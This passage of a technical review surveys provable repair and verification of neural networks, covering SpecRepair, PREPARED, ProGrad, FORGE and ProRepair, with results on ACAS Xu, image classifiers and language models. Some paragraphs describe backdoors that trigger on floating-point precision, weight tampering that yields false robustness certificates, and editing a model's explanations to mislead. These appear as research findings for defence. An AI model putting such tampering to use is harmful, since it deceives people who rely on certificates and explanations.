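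DL2's design partly explains its poor result. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues note that its built-in cross-entropy loss suits classifiers trained on labels, and that it has no stopping rule except a fixed number of iterations. But when they replaced the loss with one meant for the task, DL2 repaired nothing.

### Agreement with a faulty network

Because the ACAS Xu training data are not public, the accuracy figures in the table measure how often a repaired network agrees with the original on uniformly sampled inputs, not how often its advisories are correct. A repaired network therefore scores lower if it corrects one of the original's mistakes. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues used such samples both to retrain the network and to test it.

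Even as a measure of agreement, the 87.6% reported for nRepair is hard to accept. nRepair's gates allow the advice to change only inside the property's region. For Property 2, that region covers about 8% of the possible distances, 5% of the aircraft's own speeds and 5% of the intruder's speeds, or about 0.02% of the input range. On a uniform sample from the whole range, nRepair should therefore agree with the original network at least 99.98% of the time. The reported figure would make sense if the comparison ran the corrected copies on inputs that the gates would have kept away from them, or if it sampled from a much smaller region, but the paper does not explain it. The gap between nRepair's 87.6% and SpecRepair's 99.5% is thus weak evidence that SpecRepair preserves behaviour better.

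If the samples did cover the whole range, SpecRepair's 99.5% is also less impressive than it looks. The advice changed on 0.5% of the samples, 25 times the share that property 2 covers, so nearly all the changes would be in encounters the rule does not cover. The rule also did not require any change of advice.

One result was far worse than the median. SpecRepair's repair of network N2,7 provably satisfies property 2, but it gave the original network's advice on only 14.5% of the samples, even though the scores had changed by just 0.15 on average. Perhaps two advisories have almost equal scores over much of the input range, so that a slight shift changes which is lowest.

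The fault was avoidable. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, repaired the same network with the same retraining method. Agreement was again 14.5% when SpecRepair's own search supplied the counterexamples, but 99.5% when the verifier supplied them. The verifier alone would accept the network with 14.5% agreement, but a developer who also measures drawdown can reject it and try again with other counterexamples.

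### Robustness of digits and photographs

The other two tests use labelled images, so accuracy has its usual meaning. In each repair, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried to make a classifier robust around a single image, with a disturbance of up to 0.03 per pixel. The digit classifier had already gone through certified training and was 97.8% accurate. The CIFAR-10 classifier, a convolutional network, was 58.6% accurate.

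| | Proven repairs out of 100 | Median accuracy afterwards | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SpecRepair | 100 | 96.0% | 164 seconds |
| MNIST, nRepair | 84 | 97.3% | 36 seconds |
| MNIST, DL2 | 10 | 91.9% | 18,839 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, SpecRepair | 88 | 69.6% | 4,270 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, DL2 | 100 | 61.8% | 26,724 seconds |

SpecRepair did best on the digits, and it was the only tool that could repair several images together. It succeeded in all ten attempts with groups of 10 images, at a median accuracy of 93.1%, and in three of four attempts with groups of 25. nRepair failed on every group. But accuracy after a single repair varied widely. In SpecRepair's worst case, making the network robust around one digit lowered the network's accuracy to 69.3%, and in nRepair's worst case accuracy fell to 59.9%.

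DL2 outperformed SpecRepair on CIFAR-10, the reverse of the results on ACAS Xu and MNIST. It made the network robust in all 100 cases, while SpecRepair failed in five, ran out of time in six and got one "unknown". ERAN verified DL2's networks too, so DL2's repairs carry the same guarantee as SpecRepair's. Having five attempts at each problem helped DL2. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues suggest that DL2's counterexample search works poorly with the certified training used for the MNIST classifier, which would explain why DL2 succeeded only ten times on that dataset.

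Every successful CIFAR-10 repair left the network more accurate than the 58.6% quoted for the original. Removing counterexamples should not improve accuracy on thousands of unrelated images, and the paper does not discuss the gain. Accuracy probably rose because both tools continue ordinary training on the original images while they remove counterexamples. If the original network's training had stopped early, or had traded accuracy for robustness, further epochs would raise its accuracy whether or not it needed a repair. The detailed results for DL2 support this explanation. They list two percentages per repair, such as 64.69 and 82.70, which look like accuracy on test and training images. The two rise together, as they would if ordinary training could still improve the network.

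The experiment therefore cannot show how much accuracy repair loses on CIFAR-10, because the gain from extra training hides the loss from the penalty. A fair baseline would be the same network trained for the same additional time without counterexamples. SpecRepair's eight-point lead over DL2 may also partly reflect more training or a better training set-up. The CIFAR-10 network was already 39 points less accurate than the MNIST network before repair, so its lower accuracy afterwards may not be a sign that large inputs limit repair methods, as Bauer-Marquart and colleagues suggest.

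### Whether the loop ends

SpecRepair's own loop always stops, because it has a limit on the number of steps. The more useful question is whether a loop without that limit would always reach a network that satisfies the rule. Boetius and colleagues studied this by writing repair as one optimisation problem:

minimise J(w) subject to f(N_w(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Here w stands for the weights and J measures the damage done by the repair, such as lost accuracy. The problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each input in the region. The loop solves a version with finitely many, one for each counterexample found so far, and adds another after each failed check. If the loop stops, its network is also optimal for the full problem, because no network with a lower J satisfies even this smaller set of constraints. This assumes that each round finds the weights with the lowest J that satisfy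 its constraints, which gradient descent on a deep network does not guarantee.

For linear models, the loop always ends. f is lowest at a corner of the region, so a verifier that looks for the worst violation can always return a corner. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, and a corrected corner cannot become a counterexample again because its constraint stays on the list. The loop therefore needs at most 32 corrections. The same argument applies to a single ReLU neuron, because its output moves in only one direction as any one input increases, so the worst violation occurs at a corner. A network with hidden layers can have its worst violation anywhere inside the region, and the location can change after each repair.

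With an unbounded region, the loop can run forever. In a small example from Boetius and colleagues, the rule is

ReLU(w − x) + ReLU(−w) ≥ 1 for every number x,

and the cost is J(w) = ReLU(−w), which is zero unless w is negative. Start at w = 0. The rule fails at x = 0, and w = 1 corrects that input at no cost. The rule now fails at x = 1, so the loop moves to w = 2, then to w = 3, and so on. A solution exists at w = −1, where the second term alone equals 1 whatever x is. But w = −1 has a cost of 1, and the loop can always correct its finite list for nothing by moving further in the wrong direction.

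Even in a bounded region, the loop may never end if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples instead of the worst ones. Take the linear model y = w − x, which must not be negative for x from 0 to 1, and let the cost be |w|. The lowest-cost solution is w = 1. Suppose the verifier returns the genuine counterexamples x = 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2. After each one, the loop raises w just enough to correct it, so w also approaches 1/2 and never gets near 1. If the verifier had returned the worst violation, x = 1, the loop would have ended after one correction.

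Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, but in experiments the repair loop showed no sign of running endlessly as a result. Boetius and colleagues modified ERAN to search for the worst violation instead. On property 2, the loop repaired all 34 faulty ACAS Xu networks with the ordinary version and 28 with the modified one. The modified version often needed fewer rounds, but each round took so long that six repairs ran out of time. On a digit classifier, the ordinary version repaired all 50 groups of 25 images, at a median accuracy of 97.5%. Some repairs of other networks failed, but only because time ran out or training could not remove the listed counterexamples.

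Fast attacks can also find many of the counterexamples that the verifier would otherwise have to find. Running projected gradient descent first, and the verifier only when that failed, was the fastest way to repair the digit classifier in 70% of cases. On ACAS Xu, the attack found no counterexamples, and SpecRepair's own optimiser worked better.

Boetius and colleagues left open whether the repair loop always ends in the case that matters most for safety rules, where the network has hidden layers, the input region is bounded, and the verifier returns the worst violation. On a computer, a bounded region contains only finitely many inputs, because each number has a fixed number of bits. A loop that permanently corrects every counterexample must therefore end, provided that each round succeeds. This guarantee is too weak to help in practice, since five 32-bit inputs allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations.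 A developer still has to set a time limit and accept that some runs will end without a repaired network.

### What the certificate covers

When SpecRepair succeeds, it returns a network of the original size and shape, with a proof that the network satisfies each property in the specification for every input in that property's region. The proof does not cover other properties, so the developer must either include them in the specification or verify them again. Including more properties makes repair harder, as the timeout on the combination of five shows. However, APRNN later repaired the same network for all five.

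The two SpecRepair networks for which ERAN returned "unknown" may still be safe. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues kept ERAN's default time limit, and a longer limit or one of today's faster verifiers might determine whether they are.

The proof also depends on the arithmetic. Most verifiers produce proofs for a network that computes with exact numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after almost every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Rounding in the verifier's own calculations can also invalidate a proof.

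The annual verification competition would catch only some of these errors. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain that the organisers test reported counterexamples with standard floating-point software, but accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

### Certificates that rounding can break

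Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a program that should be about as trustworthy as such software can be, because it calculates with exact fractions and its developers formally verified it. To certify an image, the program bounds how fast the gap between the best score and any other can shrink as the image changes, then checks that a change of size ε cannot close the gap. Murray searched for pairs of inputs at most ε apart, one of them certified, that the network classified differently when run in 32-bit arithmetic.

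Such pairs existed for all three image classifiers, but only at values of ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the normal values of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray's search found no false certificate for any test image. Ordinary rounding errors were much smaller than the margin by which most images passed.

That changed when Murray altered the weights to add a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancel it in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave rounding errors after they cancel. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the same change produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total. The program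 issued these false certificates because it did not account for rounding.

To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region, and requires the gap between the scores to exceed this amount as well. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted. On five of six networks, the extra requirement eliminated few certificates. On CIFAR-10, the share of images certified fell by 27.2 percentage points, although measurements of the network in 64-bit arithmetic recovered part of the loss.

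ERAN, which supplies SpecRepair's certificates, is one of the few verifiers designed to account for rounding in the network's execution. Murray tested its GPU version. Allowing for rounding did not weaken ERAN's results for networks that run in 64-bit arithmetic. For 32-bit networks, it cut the share of CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly and ERAN proved robust from 41.3% to 3.0%, even with settings that Murray made generous to ERAN. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither ERAN nor Murray's certifier proved anything. A developer who wants the proof to hold for the repaired network as it actually runs would therefore do best to run it in 64-bit arithmetic, which should be practical for a network as small as ACAS Xu.

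Other leading tools make no such allowance. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in the 2025 competition, among verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT came third, and its developers say it maintains floating-point soundness. Murray cites it for protecting its own calculations from rounding, which is different from accounting for rounding in the deployed network.

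Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that even ERAN's allowance is not enough. The result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which varies with hardware and software and can change from one run to the next. They hid backdoors in a digit classifier that respond to the precision or order of the calculation, so the network behaves well on one machine and badly on another. All the verifiers they tested, including DeepPoly, which ERAN uses, were unsound for the deployed networks. They conclude that a verifier needs exact details of how the deployed network will compute.

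Both kinds of false certificate at realistic disturbances required someone to tamper with the weights. A developer who repairs their own network faces only ordinary rounding, and Murray's results suggest that this rarely matters. Tampering is a greater concern for someone who downloads a network together with its certificate.

An alternative is to verify the code that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct verdicts. On average, the tools gave the right verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, so they cannot yet verify a six-layer ACAS Xu network.

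The most practical way to protect a repaired network against rounding errors is to require a margin. SpecRepair's penalty disappears once f reaches zero, so retraining can leave a former counterexample on the border, where the smallest rounding error would break the rule again. Boetius and colleagues required f to reach at least 0.0001 in their experiments. This protects the listed counterexamples but not the inputs between them. To cover the whole region, the verifier would have to prove f ≥ δ instead of f ≥ 0. For property 2, f is the difference between two scores, so if rounding can move each score by at most d, a margin of δ = 2d is enough.

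## PREPARED: solving for weights with bounds over a whole region

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, by Zhe Tao and Aditya Thakur (2024), introduced PREPARED. PREPARED does the verifier's calculation while searching for new weights, whereas SpecRepair trains the weights first and verifies them afterwards. It writes bounds on the outputs over the whole region as linear constraints in which the new weights are unknowns. A linear program then finds the smallest change that keeps those bounds within the specification.

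A developer describes the input region by its sides, such as a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. Sotoudeh and Thakur constrained the corners of every linear piece in the region, and APRNN constrains the corners of the region itself. PREPARED doesn't list either set of corners, so it can handle a box around a whole image.

### Bounds that hold for any weights

A verifier uses known weights to compute the range of values each unit can take. During repair the weights are unknown, so the bounds have to be formulas that stay valid for any weights the solver returns.

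Take a unit in the first layer, with inputs xᵢ that lie between known limits lᵢ and uᵢ. The unit adds up the products wᵢxᵢ and a constant b, its bias. Each product is largest at one end of the input's range, but which end depends on the sign of wᵢ. PREPARED covers both cases by introducing an upper limit Vᵢ and a lower limit vᵢ for the product, with the constraints

Vᵢ ≥ wᵢlᵢ, Vᵢ ≥ wᵢuᵢ, vᵢ ≤ wᵢlᵢ, vᵢ ≤ wᵢuᵢ.

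These are linear in the unknowns, because lᵢ and uᵢ are plain numbers. The unit's sum then lies between z_low, the sum of the vᵢ plus b, and z_up, the sum of the Vᵢ plus b. For the ReLU that follows, the constraints are

y_up ≥ z_up, y_up ≥ 0, y_low = c·z_low,

where c is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer fixes in advance.

The upper limit is exact because the lowest value it allows is ReLU(z_up). An exact lower limit would require "y_low ≤ z_low or y_low ≤ 0", but a linear program cannot express "or", so PREPARED uses a straight line instead. The sloping upper line from the first section, u(z − l)/(u − l), would not work here because l and u for the unit's sum would have to be fixed, but they change with the weights.

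A single neuron shows the whole calculation. Let y = ReLU(wx) with w = 3, let x range from 1 to 2, and suppose y must not exceed 4. The original output reaches 6 at x = 2. The constraints are

V ≥ w, V ≥ 2w, y_up ≥ V, y_up ≥ 0, y_up ≤ 4.

Together they give 2w ≤ 4, so the smallest change lowers w from 3 to 2. The output then runs from 2 to 4, and the proof covers every x in the region. If the rule also required y to be at least 1, the same repair would work with c = 1, but with c = 0 the lower limit on y would always be 0 and the program would have no solution.

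The next layer's input limits, y_low and y_up, depend on the new weights. Multiplying them by another unknown weight would create products of unknowns, the same obstacle that restricts PRDNN to one layer at a time. PREPARED therefore freezes the weights of every edited layer after the first. A frozen weight k contributes k·y_up to the next upper limit if k is positive and k·y_low if it is negative. The biases stay free in all edited layers because they are only added.

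The program stays small enough to solve in polynomial time. A first layer that connects 784 pixels to 100 units needs 313,800 constraints.

### What loose bounds cost

These limits treat the units in a layer as if they could vary independently, as the simplest interval method does. This can force a larger repair than the property needs. The two-unit network from the first section, y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), must give outputs between −0.8 and −0.4 for x from 0.5 to 1.5. Changing one weight from 1 to 0.8 is enough, as PRDNN's repair showed. PREPARED cannot prove that repair correct, because its limits ignore the fact that the second unit rises only while the first is also rising. With c = 1 for the first unit and c = 0 for the second, the smallest change it can prove is

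y = −ReLU(0.4x + 0.2) + ReLU(0.667x − 1).

The changes add up to about 1.13 instead of 0.2. The repair also removes the bend from the interval because the second unit is now off up to x = 1.5.

The method is more restrictive for rules that allow alternatives. To handle them, Tao and Thakur switch to a mixed-integer solver, which can choose between alternatives but is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time. The solver makes one choice for the whole region. Property 8 allows "clear of conflict" or "weak left", so the repaired network must give the same one of the two at every distance, angle and speed the rule covers. The network gives the advisory with the lowest score, and the solver must keep the chosen advisory's highest possible score in the region below the lowest possible score of every other advisory. The formulation therefore excludes networks that satisfy property 8 by switching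 between the two permitted advisories.

### The competition problems

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). They tried to repair 423 cases in which a network violates a property, with a limit of ten minutes each. In a further 66 cases, the repaired network had to satisfy every property the benchmark lists for it, and the limit was an hour.

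PREPARED's evaluation uses two purpose-built baselines because no efficient method existed for regions of this kind. Both use DL2's search to find counterexamples. One corrects them with DL2's training and the other with APRNN's point repair. Each baseline alternates between search and repair until the search finds nothing more, and then the verifier α,β-CROWN checks the network. The table uses the counts for each benchmark to split the results into robustness of image classifiers and everything else.

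| Problems | Total | PREPARED | DL2 and verifier | APRNN and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property, image robustness | 211 | 211 | 54 | 3 |
| One property, other | 212 | 212 | 131 | 114 |
| All properties, image robustness | 15 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| All properties, other | 51 | 47 | 40 | 42 |

PREPARED solved all 423 single-property problems, each within 45 seconds, while the two competing methods solved 185 and 117. It solved 62 of the 66 all-property problems, while the other two solved 45 and 48.

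The "other" rows include more than safety rules. Of the 212 single-property problems, 47 come from ACAS Xu and 103 from small reinforcement-learning networks with four to eight inputs. Another 27 come from the Collins Aerospace benchmark, which mixes written "if-then" rules with robustness and monotonicity (shifting the inputs in one direction must not move the estimate the wrong way). Still, the even split means PREPARED's success does not depend on robustness problems alone.

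A perfect score on single properties is less impressive than it sounds, because the linear program nearly always has a solution. If the weights of the first edited layer and all the biases except the last ones are set to zero, the network gives the same output for every input. The last biases can then be chosen to make that output acceptable, and PREPARED's bounds prove that it is. Only the limit of 10 that Tao and Thakur placed on each parameter's change could rule out this solution. PREPARED looks for the smallest change, so it will usually do much less damage, but Goldberger and colleagues' watermark experiments showed that a small change in the weights can still ruin a classifier.

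We don't know whether that happened here, because Tao and Thakur did not measure accuracy on these problems. They said the competition supplies no data for it. But they could have measured agreement with the original network for ACAS Xu, as Bauer-Marquart and colleagues did, and public test sets exist for the image classifiers.

The all-property problems are a better test because a constant answer often fails when different regions require different outputs. PREPARED's four failures fit this explanation. Three are the Collins networks, whose estimates of remaining life must fall in different ranges for different sensor readings, and the fourth is a reinforcement-learning network. ACAS Xu, where PREPARED repaired all 42 networks, is the exception because always advising a weak left turn satisfies most of its rules.

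The totals also make the comparison with the rivals look more one-sided than it is. On ACAS Xu, the DL2 loop solved none of the 47 single-property problems but 38 of the 42 all-property ones, and the APRNN loop solved 5 and 40. Satisfying all of a network's properties can't be easier than satisfying one of them, so the low single-property scores must come from the set-up. The loops had an hour for the harder task and ten minutes for the easier one, and DL2 used batches of 256 examples instead of 32. The APRNN loop also corrected counterexamples point by point, although APRNN can repair five-dimensional regions directly.

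The test omits three of the competition's fifteen benchmarks. Two use a curved activation function that the PREPARED program did not yet support. The third is an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons, and the program ran out of memory when calculating its bounds.

### Reaching large networks through their last layers

A linear program for every weight of a modern image classifier would be far too large, so PREPARED can leave the early layers unchanged. A standard verifier first computes bounds on the values that reach the first edited layer, for every input in the region. These bounds serve as lᵢ and uᵢ in a linear program that covers only the layers from there on. Unlike the sampled ranges that PatchPro used for its largest classifiers, these bounds hold for the whole box of pixels, so the proof covers the whole box.

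The largest image networks in the tests had 17.2 million parameters (CIFAR-10) and 51.9 million (TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes). For each network, Tao and Thakur took 50 misclassified foggy photographs and required the correct label throughout a small box of inputs around each one. Editing only the last layer gave the best result for both networks. SABR and STAPS in the table are forms of certified training, which the experimenters ran in a loop with a verifier.

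| Method | CIFAR-10: boxes proved | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: time | TinyImageNet: boxes proved | TinyImageNet: accuracy | TinyImageNet: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0 of 50 | 79.24% | – | 0 of 50 | 28.85% | – |
| PREPARED | 50 | 75.25% | 88 s | 50 | 28.16% | 663 s |
| DL2 and verifier | 50 | 73.59% | 4,780 s | 47 | 22.83% | 4 hours (limit) |
| SABR and verifier | 50 | 57.10% | 38 s | 50 | 20.24% | 230 s |
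| STAPS and verifier | 50 | 57.38% | 15 s | 50 | 20.84% | 112 s |
| APRNN | 5 | 78.96% | 20 s | 12 | 28.75% | 417 s |

Among the methods that proved all 50 boxes, PREPARED kept the most accuracy, losing 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on TinyImageNet. The share of ordinary test images with provable robustness fell by about 4 points on both. Its repairs generalised less well than those from certified training with SABR. On 200 versions of the listed TinyImageNet photographs with heavier or lighter fog, PREPARED's network classified 149 correctly and SABR's classified 192.

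The boxes are extremely small. On CIFAR-10, each pixel may change by up to half a step on a 255-step brightness scale. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so the box around an image contains no other image that such a file could store. On TinyImageNet, the limit is one full step.

Freezing the early layers limits what a repair can do. If the frozen layers turn two different inputs into nearly the same internal numbers, no change to the last layer can separate them. The bounds on those numbers also widen from layer to layer, so in a deep network with a large input region, the bounds on the last layer's inputs may be too wide to be useful. The last layer of a classifier also has few weights when there are few labels. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, point out that text classifiers usually have two to five labels, so a repair confined to the last layer soon has too few weights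 to adjust as the list of required corrections grows.

WARP edits the layer before the last one, where the number of weights depends on the size of the model instead of the number of labels. An activation function now follows the edited weights, so their effect on the scores is no longer linear. WARP uses a linear approximation of this effect to solve for a small change, then repeats from the new weights. Hsu and colleagues check the final network exactly on each listed sentence. On two text classifiers, WARP corrected every listed sentence and kept every listed prediction that was supposed to stay the same. It also certifies a radius around each repaired sentence, but the radius applies to the numbers entering the edited layer and does not identify which rewordings of the sentence are safe.

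### One or two sentences in BERT

PREPARED's own language test used a 12-layer BERT text model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The verifier was DeepT, which can handle transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Tao and Thakur kept the sentences that DeepT could process and required the model to label them correctly even after a small change in the numbers it works with.

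| | Disturbance 0.0001 | Disturbance 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 66 | 26 |
| Proved before repair | 60 | 25 |
| Proved after PREPARED | 66 | 26 |
| Proved after DL2 and verifier | 52 | 23 |
| Proved after APRNN | 61 | 23 |
| Accuracy after PREPARED (84.07% before) | 83.52% | 82.42% |
| Time for PREPARED | 981 s | 326 s |

PREPARED was the only method to finish with a proof for every sentence, but most sentences already had one before repair. At the smaller disturbance, six lacked a proof. At the larger disturbance, one did according to the results table, or two according to the paper's text, and repair lowered accuracy by 1.65 points. Some of the missing proofs may not have indicated faults in the network, because DeepT is an incomplete verifier and can fail to prove a property that holds.

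The experiment shows that the method runs on a transformer, but it is much weaker evidence that the method can remove faults from one. A disturbance of 0.0001 is also probably too small to turn one word into another.

### A physical law as the rule

In one test, the rules came from physics rather than from labelled examples or a benchmark. Tao and Thakur trained a network to predict how hot rock rises through the Earth's mantle, then used PREPARED to impose conservation of mass and the condition that no rock flows through the boundary. The region was the set of all blends of the training examples.

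Ordinary training left an error of about 0.000016 in the conservation of mass. The repair reduced it to about 10⁻¹², the same as in the reference simulation, and cut the boundary error from 0.59 to about 0.0000002. However, the average prediction error rose from 0.26% to 0.50%. Conservation of mass is a rule that experts can write down exactly and that applies everywhere, whereas a box around one photograph covers only images close to it.

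### ProGrad: constraints on how outputs change

Some requirements concern an output's gradient, which is how fast the output changes with the input. A control engineer might require that a small change in a sensor reading never causes a large change in the command. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) presents ProGrad, which enforces such constraints at a finite list of inputs.

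At x = 0.5, only the first unit of the two-unit network is on, so the gradient is −1 times that unit's inner weight. At x = 1.5, both units are on, and the gradient is the second inner weight minus the first. Both gradients are linear in the inner weights as long as the output weights stay fixed and no unit switches on or off. Like APRNN, ProGrad therefore constrains each unit to stay on or off at each listed input, and solves a linear program. To make the gradient at x = 0.5 no steeper than −0.8, it would reduce the first weight from 1 to 0.8.

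The experiments with language models explained the models' answers using Integrated Gradients, which gives each word, or part of a word, a share of the credit for the answer. It averages the gradient over steps from a blank input to the actual sentence, then multiplies that average by the total change in the input. Tao and Thakur collected film-review sentences that a small model (Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters or Qwen3 with 1.7 billion) had misclassified and a larger model of the same family had labelled correctly. They then required the small model's credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, to match the larger model's to within 0.05 for 100 sentences or 0.1 for 200.

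| Model and sentences | Scores within the limit, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 100 | 25.45% → 100% | 60.55% → 60.67% | 9 minutes |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 200 | 38.15% → 100% | 60.55% → 59.63% | 10 minutes |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 100 | 26.55% → 100% | 85.89% → 88.19% | 28 minutes |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 200 | 35.73% → 100% | 85.89% → 88.07% | 32 minutes |

Two common ways of fine-tuning language models never got more than about two thirds of the scores within the limit, and usually damaged accuracy.

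The guarantee covers only the listed sentences. For each one, the credit that one explanation method gives to each word, calculated in 25 steps, is close to the credit that word gets in the larger model. The constraint does not require the model to label even these sentences correctly, and it does not cover whether the model will give dangerous advice, follow instructions or tell the truth.

Even the explanation may be misleading. ProGrad edited only the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into scores for the next word. The explanation came to resemble the larger model's, but all the earlier processing of the sentence, which is most of the computation it is supposed to explain, stayed the same. Tao and Thakur warn that someone could use the method to tamper with a network's interpretation.

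In a related experiment on photographs, the guarantee extended little to similar inputs. ProGrad forced the explanations of ResNet152, an image classifier, to match a reference on 1,000 noisy photographs, and met every constraint. On 4,000 versions of similar photographs with different amounts of noise, the share of explanation pixels within a looser limit rose only from 33% to 42%, though this was still more than the fine-tuning methods achieved.

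The test closest to a control system used a small network trained to learn a curve whose gradient must stay between −x and x. ProGrad removed all violations at the 2,048 sampled points, where ordinary training had left a violation rate of 4.3%. The network's activation functions are curved, so its gradient can still leave the permitted range between samples, although Tao and Thakur call the repaired network safe. They name constraints over whole regions as future work.

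### Blocking a toxic word

Tao and Thakur acknowledge in *PREPARED* that a safety property for a chatbot may be hard or impossible to write down. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which repairs language models that produce toxic or biased text, avoids this problem by starting from a single bad output. It lets the model continue a prompt and scores the growing text with a toxicity classifier until the score crosses a threshold. It then removes recent words one at a time to find the one most responsible for the score, and tries the model's other leading candidates in its place. The classifier sorts these candidates into toxic and acceptable.

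One version of FORGE then changes the final layer so that the best acceptable candidate outscores the chosen toxic ones by a set margin. The internal numbers h at that point in the text are fixed and no activation function follows, so the difference between two candidates' scores,

(w_acceptable − w_toxic)·h,

is exactly linear in the weights. This is point repair of an output layer, the easiest case in the first section, applied to a vocabulary instead of a handful of labels.

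On five open models, FORGE reduced toxicity and bias more than fine-tuning did, with little loss of fluency. The margin is exact, but it applies only to the chosen candidates at one position after one text. Changing one word of the prompt changes h, and the certificate no longer applies. The classifier can also be wrong about which words are toxic. FORGE also checks each edit by having the model regenerate the whole continuation, and keeps the edit if the sentence's toxicity score has not risen, so an edit can pass both checks and leave the sentence as toxic as before.

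## ProRepair: changing early layers and splitting the input region

PREPARED scales to large networks by changing only their last layers. ProRepair, which Ma and colleagues presented at a computer security conference in October 2025, leaves the last layers unchanged and trains the earlier ones.

ProRepair treats the network as two parts. The early layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called its features, and the final layers turn the features into scores. The final part contains one layer of activation functions in small networks and two in larger ones. The set of features that lead to acceptable scores is called the preimage of the acceptable outputs. ProRepair finds a small box inside this set and trains the early layers to move the features of faulty inputs towards it.

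### A target among the features

The search starts with a box of radius r around the faulty input's features. For each requirement, bound propagation through the final layers gives a linear lower bound on the margin by which points in the box meet it. If no bound falls below zero, the whole box is acceptable and the search ends. Otherwise, the centre moves to the corner of the box that looks best for the failing requirements, and the check repeats.

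In the two-unit network from the first section, y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), the features can be the sums that enter the two ReLUs, x and x − 1. The output must again lie between −0.8 and −0.4. At x = 1.5 the features are (1.5, 0.5) and the output is −1. With r = 0.1, the value ProRepair uses in most tests, two moves are enough:

| Centre of the box | Outputs inside the box |
|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5) | −1.2 to −0.8 |
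| (1.4, 0.6) | −1.0 to −0.6 |
| (1.3, 0.7) | −0.8 to −0.4 |

The centre of the last box becomes the target. Gradient descent then adjusts the early layers to reduce the distance between the input's features and the target. Training stops once every listed input has an acceptable output, which can happen before the features reach the box. Suppose it changes only the two constants. Once they have gone from 0 to −0.1 and from −1 to −0.9, the features at x = 1.5 are (1.4, 0.6), the output is −0.8, and training stops with the network

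y = −ReLU(x − 0.1) + ReLU(x − 0.9).

Training moves the features towards the centre of the box rather than its nearest point, because the distance to the nearest point falls to zero at the surface and training could stall just outside. Ma and colleagues prove that features within a distance r of the centre always give an acceptable output.

ProRepair's guarantee for a list of points is modest. It runs the network on each listed input and returns the network only if all of them pass, a check that a developer could also do after ordinary fine-tuning. The box mainly helps repairs generalise. When Ma and colleagues replaced the box with a single target point found by gradient descent, accuracy stayed high, but the repairs carried over less well to other faulty inputs.

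### Repairing the worst input, then splitting

To repair a region, ProRepair first bounds the outputs of the whole network over it and uses the bounds to pick the input that looks worst. If the network is wrong at that input, point repair corrects it. ProRepair then recomputes the bounds, cuts in half every part of the region that still fails, and repeats.

In the example, the region runs from x = 0.5 to 1.5. Using the flat lower line for the second ReLU (k = 0 in the rule from the first section), the bound on the original output is −x, which is lowest at x = 1.5. That is the input repaired above. For the new network, the sloping line (k = 1) gives

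y ≥ −(x − 0.1) + (x − 0.9) = −0.8,

and the upper line gives y ≤ −0.4x − 0.2, which is at most −0.4 on the interval. Correcting one input has repaired the whole region, and the bounds prove it without any splitting.

Splitting is needed when the bounds are too loose, as in the first section's attempt to prove y ≥ −1.2 for the original network. The suspect input x = 1.5 satisfies this bound, so there is nothing to repair, but the proof succeeds only after splitting the input region at x = 1, which makes the computed bounds exact.

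To keep the number of pieces down, ProRepair cuts one input's range at a time. It chooses the input with the largest product

width of the range × total steepness of the failing bounds in that input.

For example, a range 2 units wide with a steepness of 0.1 scores 0.2, while a range half a unit wide with a steepness of 1 scores 0.5 and is chosen first. PatchPro's rule, in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, is similar but uses the slope of the training loss. On ACAS Xu, ProRepair completed all 36 repairs with the full score, in 4.4 seconds on average, and 34 when it chose by width alone, in 7.5 seconds on average.

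### What the theorem promises

Ma and colleagues prove that the algorithm for regions returns a network only if the network meets the specification. The algorithm stops successfully only when every lower bound on every piece is at least zero. Since the true margin is never below its bound and the pieces together cover the region, the true margin is at least zero throughout the region.

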